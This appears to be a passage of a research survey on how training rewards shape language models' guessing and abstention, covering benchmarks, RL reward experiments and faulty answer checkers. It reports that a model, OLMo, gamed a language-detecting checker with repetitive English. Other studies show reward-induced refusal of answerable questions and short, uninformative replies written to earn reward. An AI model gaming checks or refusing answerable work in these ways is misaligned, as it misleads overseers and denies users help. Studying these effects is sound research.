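Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a language model only continues text and has no internal state that corresponds to ignorance. When its training text contains little about a subject, possible continuations become less probable, but the model cannot distinguish a rare fact from a missing one and produces something plausible. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase the model has learned to produce in familiar contexts. If they are right, rewards cannot teach a model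 to abstain at the right times, and it fails to do so because it lacks the ability.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence comes from an external program that checked a model's answers against a database of US rivers or philosophers and blocked any it could not confirm. No false answer got through. But a checker with access to the right answers can block wrong ones whether or not the model can detect its own uncertainty. Ackermann and Emanuilov also report that models kept giving some false answers even after prompting or further training gave them the option to abstain, though those methods may still have reduced hallucinations.

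The SimpleQA results provide a better test. The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose from 0% to 90%, but this doesn't prove that they knew when to abstain, since they could have abstained on random questions. However, random abstention can only move an average score towards zero. When told to guess, GPT-5 got half the questions right, so if it answered nearly all of them, it would have scored about zero with a penalty of 1. When the researchers stated that penalty, it scored 0.18. The other three models also made gains that random abstention could not produce. By the same calculation, Grok 4 went from about −0.02 to 0.22, Claude Opus 4.5 from −0.08 to 0.14, and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.42 to 0.46.

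GPT-5-mini's abstentions were selective too, mostly holding back answers that would have been wrong. The instruction to guess made the model answer about another 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction.

These results contradict the claim that models have no usable information about their own ignorance. They also fit OpenAI's point that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. In OpenAI's example, a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge how sure it is.

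When the stated penalty was high (3 or 9), however, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than nine tenths at a penalty of 9. Either they could not judge their confidence well enough, or the instruction was not enough to override their habit of answering.

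The consistency check raised their scores at these penalties as well. It uses no outside facts, so the models' own answers contained information about likely errors that the models did not use by default. That part of their overconfidence does not come from a firm limit on ability. But a model can repeat the same falsehood and pass the check. In the test without a stated rule, the four models still answered 9% to 20% of questions wrongly after the check. This supports a weaker version of the objection, that eliminating hallucinations requires an outside source of facts. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves accept that incentives "may reduce the frequency of guesses".

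### How often current models guess

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that deducts marks for wrong answers. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

The rates differ greatly between companies. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting and the Google models at high effort.

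The benchmark's overall scores fit a penalty of one mark per wrong answer. From the scores and rates, one can work out roughly how often each of the October models was right and wrong, and how it would have scored with a larger penalty if its answers had stayed the same:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, $L=1$ | Score, $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 44 |
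| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads on accuracy but comes second with a penalty of 1 and last with a penalty of 3. It might have abstained more if the questions had stated the larger penalty, as the older models did on SimpleQA.

A model can have a high hallucination rate without deliberately guessing, because it may assign high confidence to false answers. A low rate does not prove good judgement either, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

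#### Why the differences do not reveal a cause

All of these companies face the same public benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%, so the benchmarks alone cannot determine how often a model guesses. The companies also use different training data, rewards and model designs, and may differ in how cautious they want their products to be. Ravikumar distinguishes between the reward used in training, the selection of models by benchmark score, and product decisions. A hallucination rate reflects all three, along with the model's ability to judge its own confidence. Isolating the reward's effect requires the retraining test described earlier, in which only the score changes.

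Changes between one company's successive models are also hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% to 51% when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, while accuracy rose only modestly. This suggests that the models' tendency to answer changed much more than their knowledge. But the rate then rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the updated test in October to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

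At Google, less guessing came with lower accuracy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon got 50% of AA-Omniscience questions right in September, 5 percentage points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its overall score was 42, almost level with GPT-6 Astra's 43, although GPT-6 Astra got 63% right. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have preferred the older Gemini model. AA-Omniscience may have given Google a reason to accept the loss, but Google may also have wanted a more cautious product for other reasons. Argon's guessing rate fell from 15% in September to 4% in October, but the October figure comes from an updated version of the benchmark.

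AA-Omniscience is now one of nine tests that count towards the firm's main ranking, so abstaining when unsure can improve a model's place on at least one prominent leaderboard. It is unclear whether this has influenced training. OpenAI said in 2025 that its newer models hallucinated less and that it was working to reduce the problem further, but it did not attribute the improvement to a change in training rewards or headline scores. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, but they do not say that it replaced accuracy as a headline score or affected training. They also say that Google used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result when it launched Gemini 3 in late 2025, contrary to the intentions of the test's creators.

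## Training experiments on when models say "I don't know"

Several research teams have trained small, openly available models and varied the reward for saying "I don't know" to isolate its effect. When the teams rewarded only right answers, the models almost stopped abstaining. When they rewarded abstaining more than a wrong answer, the models abstained again, and some also refused questions they could answer.

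### How a right-or-wrong reward removes abstention

Most of these teams used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the algorithms described earlier that give each output an advantage relative to its group.

Suppose a model produces a group of four outputs, with one right answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". A two-level reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other outputs −0.58. Training therefore discourages abstention as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer. If a group has no right answer, every reward and every advantage is 0, so training on that group does nothing to restore abstention.

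A three-level reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The same group now has an average reward of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so abstaining has an advantage of +0.30.

| Four outputs | Abstaining, two-level | Wrong answer, two-level | Abstaining, three-level | Wrong answer, three-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
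| 1 right, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | 0 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Under the three-level reward, training reinforces abstention whenever a group has more wrong answers than right ones. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule in *TIAR*, and it matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of one mark.

The two-level reward gives wrong answers no more credit than abstentions, yet models still give wrong answers after training. A likely reason is that "I don't know" is the same phrase whatever the question. When training makes it rarer on easy questions, it also becomes rarer on hard ones, and a model that neither knows the answer nor abstains has to give a wrong one. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured this kind of spillover in a model that judged whether a statement followed from given rules. Before reinforcement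 learning, an update on statements that followed shifted the model's verdict on statements that did not follow about as much as an update on those statements directly.

### Changing only the reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on factual questions with the same algorithm and data, changing only the reward. Abstention soon fell almost to zero under the two-level reward but persisted under the three-level reward. The training curves fit the derivation, with abstention becoming more common in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one right answer.

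They also tried two other rewards for abstaining, keeping the reward for a right answer at 1 and for a wrong one at −1. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could consult retrieved documents. The second column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
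| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (two-level) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (three-level) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The trained versions abstained more often with each increase in the reward for abstaining. All four started from the same model, so neither limited ability nor pretraining data can explain the differences between them. This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that a score can cause learned avoidance.

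The abstentions were also fairly selective. Switching from the two-level to the three-level reward cut wrong answers by 20 percentage points and right answers by less than 4. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with three levels abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with two levels answered nearly all of them wrong.

Accuracy alone would again favour the version that guesses. When another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered without retrieved documents, the two-level reward raised its accuracy from 30.6% to 35.3%, but wrong answers rose from 48.1% to 64.5%.

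### Adding problems that have no answer

Another way to reward abstention is to include questions for which it is the only correct response. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did this with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A language model altered some of them so that they had no definite answer. One altered problem asks which number someone erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, given the average of the rest. It omits the fact that the list starts at 1, so nobody can work out the answer. A model trained only on ordinary problems assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

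Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The model scored 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. Ordinary training included no unanswerable problems, so replying "I don't know" always scored 0.

Refusals fell in all four models after ordinary training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Shi and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average, so the loss of abstention is not limited to algorithms that compare rewards within a group.

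They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. Each cell below gives the result of ordinary training, followed by the result with the replacements. The first three result columns show refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last shows accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Word problems | Altered competition problems | Factual questions | GSM8K accuracy |
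|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.80 |

The three larger models refused most unanswerable mathematics problems and still solved nearly as many ordinary ones as before, so they could often tell the two apart. Some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty training problems, since about 13% of the alterations reviewers checked did not work as intended.

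The factual results are harder to interpret. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that refused every factual question would score 1.00.

#### The model that barely recovered

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still refused almost no unanswerable mathematics problems. It may have been unable to recognise them, or it may have said "I don't know" so rarely that training had almost nothing to reinforce. It may also have objected in other words, which would not have counted because the scorer required the final answer to be exactly "I don't know."

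Raising the share of unanswerable problems to 30% increased the same model's average refusal rate on the unanswerable tests to about 0.9, while its accuracy on answerable problems stayed close to its best. This is evidence against a firm limit. But training on three times as many unanswerable problems might have taught the model to recognise them, rather than giving an existing ability more chances to earn a reward.

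Researchers could separate these explanations by sampling many outputs from the untrained model on pairs of original and altered problems, and counting refusals in any wording. If the model refused the altered versions more often, even at very low rates, it could already distinguish the two kinds to some extent. Researchers could then teach it to say "I don't know" on randomly chosen problems, so that it saw the words but not when to use them, and repeat the training with 10% unanswerable problems. If refusals then rose mainly on the unanswerable problems, the obstacle would have been that refusals were too rare before. If they rose equally on both kinds, the model probably could not tell the two apart.

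Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did something close to the second step in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. Their two-billion-parameter model answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, even when told to answer only if certain. After reinforcement learning, its abstention rate was zero, although the penalty was 0.25 for abstaining and 1 for a wrong answer. When, before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, it ended up abstaining on 39% of problems, even though the penalty for abstaining was now 0.5.

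Scarcity had therefore kept the model from abstaining. But it was not clear that the model now chose well when to abstain. It was right on 57% of the problems it attempted, compared with 66% for the version that never abstained, though the random examples may have made it worse at mathematics. The test set had only about 100 problems.

A small model can learn when to abstain. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The model still performed well on answerable questions.

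#### Whether the added problems reveal an ability or teach one

Shi and colleagues kept the models, algorithm and marking rule the same, but replacing problems changed both what the models practised on and how often refusing earned a reward. Their comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of the reward, whereas Wei and colleagues' comparison can.

Some details suggest that the larger models already had much of the ability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training. When at least 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the two larger instruction-tuned models often reached a high, steady refusal rate within 50 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, needed 100 to 150. If training mostly brought back an existing behaviour, one would expect it to return quickly. But the study does not report how often the models refused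 answerable problems before training, so their early refusals may have been indiscriminate. It also remains unclear whether the smallest model already had the ability.

The remedy is also unreliable. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model refused 52.2% of the test questions and its accuracy was 30.5%, compared with 47.2% when none were. A version first trained on example searches refused only 1.8% with the same share of unanswerable questions.

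### When models abstain too much

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also compared two-level and three-level rewards, on short factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. They then tested their own method, KARL, which rewards abstaining only if none of the model's outputs for that question is right. Otherwise, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. The last column of the table subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is how the three-level reward would score each model.

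| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama, two-level | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| Llama, three-level | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, two-level | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 |
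| Qwen, three-level | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

Gao and colleagues regard the three-level models as too cautious. The last column supports this for Llama, where KARL abstained less and scored higher, but not for Qwen. Qwen could answer few of the questions correctly, and the model that abstained on 83% of questions scored higher than KARL. KARL discourages abstaining even when only one output in a group is right, so it encourages some guesses that will probably be wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

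Training with the three-level reward failed when each step used 64 questions, the smallest number tested. The model came to abstain on every question, and it stopped learning because every output then scored the same. Gao and colleagues trace this to groups of outputs that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, which were the most common groups affecting abstention early in training. Training on such a group always reinforces abstaining, and the habit can spread to questions the model could answer.

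#### Refusing questions the model can answer

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, observed this spread directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong, and penalised wrong answers. They then tested it on 500 new questions of the kind it knew well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

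A control experiment removed the reward signal from the poorly known questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000. The model had therefore learned to avoid answers it knew because of the reward signal on the poorly known questions. The penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the collapse, because its effect weakens along with the reward's as answers become rare. A single run with a seven-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

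Che and colleagues argue that this kind of collapse happens only when a model would lose marks on average by answering every training question. That helps explain why Wei and colleagues' model, which had documents to consult, stayed more willing to answer than Gao and colleagues' models did. It also fits Jha and colleagues' results on medical multiple-choice questions. With the same three-level reward, a model that started with 47% accuracy abstained on 78% of questions, while one that started with 68% accuracy abstained on 16%.

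Bottman and Oblomkov tested how large the penalty for wrong answers can get before a model stops answering. Their model got about 70% of school mathematics problems right when it answered. At that accuracy, answering everything scores worse than abstaining on everything once the penalty exceeds about 2.3 marks. At a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering, which they attribute to its accuracy improving during training. At about 9, it said it didn't know on at least 97% of problems in both runs. Abstaining on everything scores better than answering everything at that penalty, but a model that could identify the problems it was sure of and answer only those would score higher still.

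Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose three outputs in a group of four abstain and the other is wrong. With a penalty of 1, the wrong answer's advantage is −1.73. With a penalty of 9, the average and the standard deviation both grow ninefold, so the advantage is still −1.73. A right answer in its place would have an advantage of +1.73. So once attempts are rare, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the designer chose a penalty of 9 to require 90%. Che and colleagues confirmed that the penalty's size stops mattering when attempts are rare, in experiments that trained only a small component that decides whether to answer.

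#### Abstention that does not come back

Gao and colleagues' full method has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a two-level reward, which strengthens right answers without favouring abstention, and the other half use the KARL reward. In the second, every question uses the KARL reward. When they used the two-level reward for every question in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining entirely. The second stage never restored abstention, because the model no longer produced any abstentions for the KARL reward to reinforce.

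Llama abstained on 6% of questions before training and on 40.6% after training with a mixed first stage. Its later failure to abstain therefore resulted from the earlier reward. A researcher who saw only the second stage might have concluded that the model could not learn to abstain.

### Giving abstention full credit

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a binary reward that does not discourage abstention. A second model compares each reply with documents from the web and scores it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer.

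By the reward formula given earlier, outputs with equal rewards keep their starting proportions relative to each other if there is a penalty for drifting, so the model does not learn to always abstain. Suppose it starts out answering a familiar question correctly 80% of the time, wrongly 19% and abstaining 1%. If training eliminates the wrong answers, it will be right about 99% of the time. On an unfamiliar question, it might start with 1% right answers, 95% wrong answers and 4% abstentions. Without the wrong answers, it will abstain 80% of the time. The abstentions end up mostly on unfamiliar questions, provided that the model sometimes abstained on them before training.

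Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on real users' requests and tested it on short questions, first with permission to abstain and then with an instruction to make its best guess:

| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, abstaining allowed | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
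| Accuracy when told to guess | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

PopQA questions cover facts, many of them obscure, and GPQA questions are hard multiple-choice science problems. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. When told to guess, it was about as accurate as before, so it had not lost the knowledge.

On PopQA, the model got 18.0% of all questions right when it could abstain and 20.6% when it had to guess. If the instruction to guess left its other answers unchanged, it guessed correctly on only about 5% of the questions it had declined on PopQA and about 17% on GPQA, so most of its abstentions replaced wrong answers.

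Chen and colleagues also tried other rewards. One, based on the share of supported claims in a reply, left 42.3% of short answers wrong on average, compared with 27.6% for their own reward. The study shows that the model could abstain selectively, but not that an earlier reward had suppressed this, because they did not train a version in which abstaining earned nothing. The result also depends on the penalty for drifting. When it was too weak, the model earned its reward by writing very short, uninformative replies.

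## Answer checkers that reject correct mathematics

Developers often train language models on mathematics because the answers seem easy to check. Most problems have one right answer, but there are many ways to write it. Checking programs accept only some of them, so a model can solve a problem correctly and receive no reward.

### How a checker compares answers

Developers usually tell the model to put its final answer in a marked box. The checker extracts its contents, rewrites them in a standard form and compares the result with an answer key. The checker in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), for example, turns fractions into decimals and typesetting commands into plain text. It gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

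Such rules miss many equivalent answers. A checker may reject 12/36 when the key says 1/3, according to Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, list many other mismatches, including these:

| Answer key | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| $(-\infty, -5)$ | $k < -5$ |
| $2^{-2/3}$ | $1/\sqrt[3]{4}$ |
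| 16, 3, 1, 1 | w = 16, d = 3, a = 1, b = 1 |
| Any odd number of participants | odd |

More rules could fix the first three rows. To accept "odd", a program has to understand the question.

### Correct answers among the rejected ones

Xu and colleagues measured how often correct answers were rejected in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. A seven-billion-parameter model answered each problem four times, and a widely used rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 of its boxed answers. Two other language models re-marked the rejected answers and both judged the same 87,000, or 38.5%, to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

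Although 38.5% of the checker's rejections were mistaken, it rejected a smaller share of all correct answers. The model gave about a million answers, so if the checker accepted nearly all the others, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct ones. In other studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, rule-based checkers reject, on average, 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics, but 42% to 65% on general science questions.

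These counts depend on what one accepts as correct. Xu and colleagues' examples of mistaken rejections include 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, but a strict teacher might reject those answers too.

The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the key or in the model's answer. The next was formatting, such as missing spaces, and then notation, such as writing an interval as an inequality. In one set of school problems, CN_K12, more than half the rejections were mistaken.

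#### What training gained from fixing them

Xu and colleagues next trained two Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems, with eight answers per problem. On average, about 20% of the answers in training were correct but rejected. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every answer wrong for 50% of problems. When language models marked the answers again, this fell to 35%. So for about 15% of problems, the models found a right answer but learned nothing from it, because every answer in the group scored zero.

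TinyV is a small language model meant to correct mistaken rejections by rechecking only the answers that Prime Verifier has rejected. It added 6% to training time. The table compares models trained with and without it on problems prone to mistaken rejections.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
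| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain came on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. But Prime Verifier marked those three tests, and it could have missed correct answers in the forms that TinyV had rewarded.

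Language models graded the answers on HardVerify-Math, so a correct answer in an unusual form should not have lost marks. The gap of 6 to 10 points therefore suggests that the models trained with rules alone had learned to solve fewer of these problems, not that they had learned to avoid a form of answer.

Checkers can also be wrong much less often when they reject an answer than when they accept one. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, asked language models to look for errors in answers to olympiad problems. About 96% to 97% of the rejections were right. But the models caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers, and 44% to 46% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

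### How random errors weaken the learning signal

Suppose that a checker's errors are random. Write FN for the share of correct answers it rejects and FP for the share of wrong answers it accepts. A correct answer then earns $1-\text{FN}$ on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN},$$

which statisticians call Youden's index.

Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and its checker rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones.

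| | Perfect checker | Faulty checker |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a correct answer | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average reward over all answers | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Correct answer compared with the average | +0.60 | +0.42 |
| Wrong answer compared with the average | −0.40 | −0.28 |

Both numbers at the bottom shrink to 0.7 of their former size, which is $1-0.1-0.2$. Training still favours correct answers, but less strongly. If $J$ is zero, correct and wrong answers get the same reward on average, so the model can't learn from it. If $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers. Rad and colleagues injected random errors while training a model to write Python programs, and its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative, as predicted.

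The training algorithm GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. In Rad and colleagues' derivation, this makes the gap between correct and wrong answers $J/\sigma$. On hard problems, false positives then shrink this gap more than false negatives do, because they give many wrong answers the same reward as the rare correct one. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the gap is 4.6 with a perfect checker. It falls to 3.8 if the checker rejects 30% of correct answers, but to 1.5 if it accepts 30% of wrong ones, although $J$ is 0.7 in both cases.

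Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy, so random checker errors change only the speed of learning. Late in training, cutting the model's remaining errors tenfold takes about three times as much total training with a perfect checker, but ten times as much with one that randomly rejects some correct answers.

The prediction also assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, the reward formula given earlier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/b}$, so final accuracy depends on $J$. If a model starts out right half the time and $b$ is 0.1, it ends up right more than 99.9% of the time with a perfect checker, and 88% when $J$ is 0.2.

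### The dispute over how much noise training tolerates

Lv and colleagues report more optimistic results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and reversed every reward for a random share of the questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of the questions ($J = 0.2$), the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. With 50% reversed ($J = 0$), training failed.

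They suggest that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning that is worth rewarding. To test this, they rewarded stock phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored the answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before the model's reasoning grew too long to finish. But this result weakens their case that models tolerate noisy rewards. If a model can reach 70% with a reward that ignores correctness, then reaching 72% under heavy noise is little evidence of how well it learns from faulty marks.

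The tolerance also varies between models. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4.

Other experiments with random errors found larger losses. Gupta and Joshi report that uncorrected noise in Cai and colleagues' experiments lowered final accuracy and damaged abilities outside mathematics. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) describes training as highly sensitive to faulty rewards, and Gupta and Joshi put the losses at 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of the loss may come from the training setup, since restoring a common limit on update size recovered about 6 points. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) found that the gap persisted when two small Qwen models used more computing power to give more answers per problem.

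Cai and colleagues propose correcting the reward for known error rates. One correction replaces the reward $r$ with $(r-\text{FP})/J$. In the example above, an accepted answer would then earn 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so the reward would average 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Another correction needs only the false negative rate, which developers can estimate by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

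#### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that random reversals are a poor model of real mistakes. They also re-examined an earlier experiment that had seemed to show models learning from answer keys that were 100% wrong. The experiment used answers that a checker had rejected as its keys, but eight in a sample of 20 were correct. A fuller review removed 16.4% of the keys, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. These mistaken rejections had made bad data look less harmful than it is.

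Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on truly wrong answer keys scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than the version trained on correct ones. It did no better than a version rewarded for boxing any answer. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Five refinements of the training algorithm, including one of Cai and colleagues' corrections, did not help when half the keys were wrong.

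Unlike random noise, a wrong answer key rejects every correct answer to a question and rewards one particular wrong answer, in this case one that the model already tended to give. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two sides mostly studied different kinds of error. That explains the conflict between Lv and colleagues and Zhu and Kang, but not why experiments that all used random errors got different results. For those differences, Gupta and Joshi point to fixed training budgets, drift penalties and differences between models.

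Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on MATH-500 under faulty rewards may also reflect problems it had already seen. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%.

### Planting a rejection that models can avoid

A model cannot learn to avoid random errors, so those experiments don't show what happens when a checker always rejects the same form of answer. Egashira and colleagues planted consistent errors of this kind in their arithmetic task. The models added and subtracted three to six decimal numbers, and a program computed the exact results, so the true accuracy was known throughout. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four answers per question.

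One checker rejected any answer containing the code that opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Models trained with a faultless checker used this code often. Another checker rejected answers without the code. The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems in one try.

| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
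| Faultless | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects answers with the code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects answers without the code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Both models dropped the rejected code and lost half a point of accuracy or less. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half its correct answers at random. A model can avoid predictable rejections by changing how it writes, so they reduce its accuracy less than random ones do. But OLMo also lost almost 9 points when it had to include the code, so being able to write in a way the checker accepts does not guarantee full recovery within 500 steps.

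The checker that rejected English delayed learning longer than the one that rejected the typesetting code, but both models got past it and then improved at arithmetic. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo exploited a weakness in langdetect, the program the checker used to guess a text's language, by writing repetitive English words.

OLMo therefore kept writing in English, but learned to do so in a way that the program failed to recognise. A researcher who used langdetect to measure the effect would wrongly conclude that both models had switched languages. The reward encouraged the models to avoid the label "English", and switching languages was only one way to do that.

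### When no accepted form is available

In all these cases, the model could give the same correct answer in a form that the checker accepted. Egashira and colleagues argue that if a checker instead rejects every answer in a whole domain, such as all of geometry, learning in that domain can do no more than level off. They did not test this, but the claim follows from the earlier point that a group of all-zero scores provides no signal. The problems in Xu and colleagues' study on which the checker rejected every correct answer are a natural example on a small scale.

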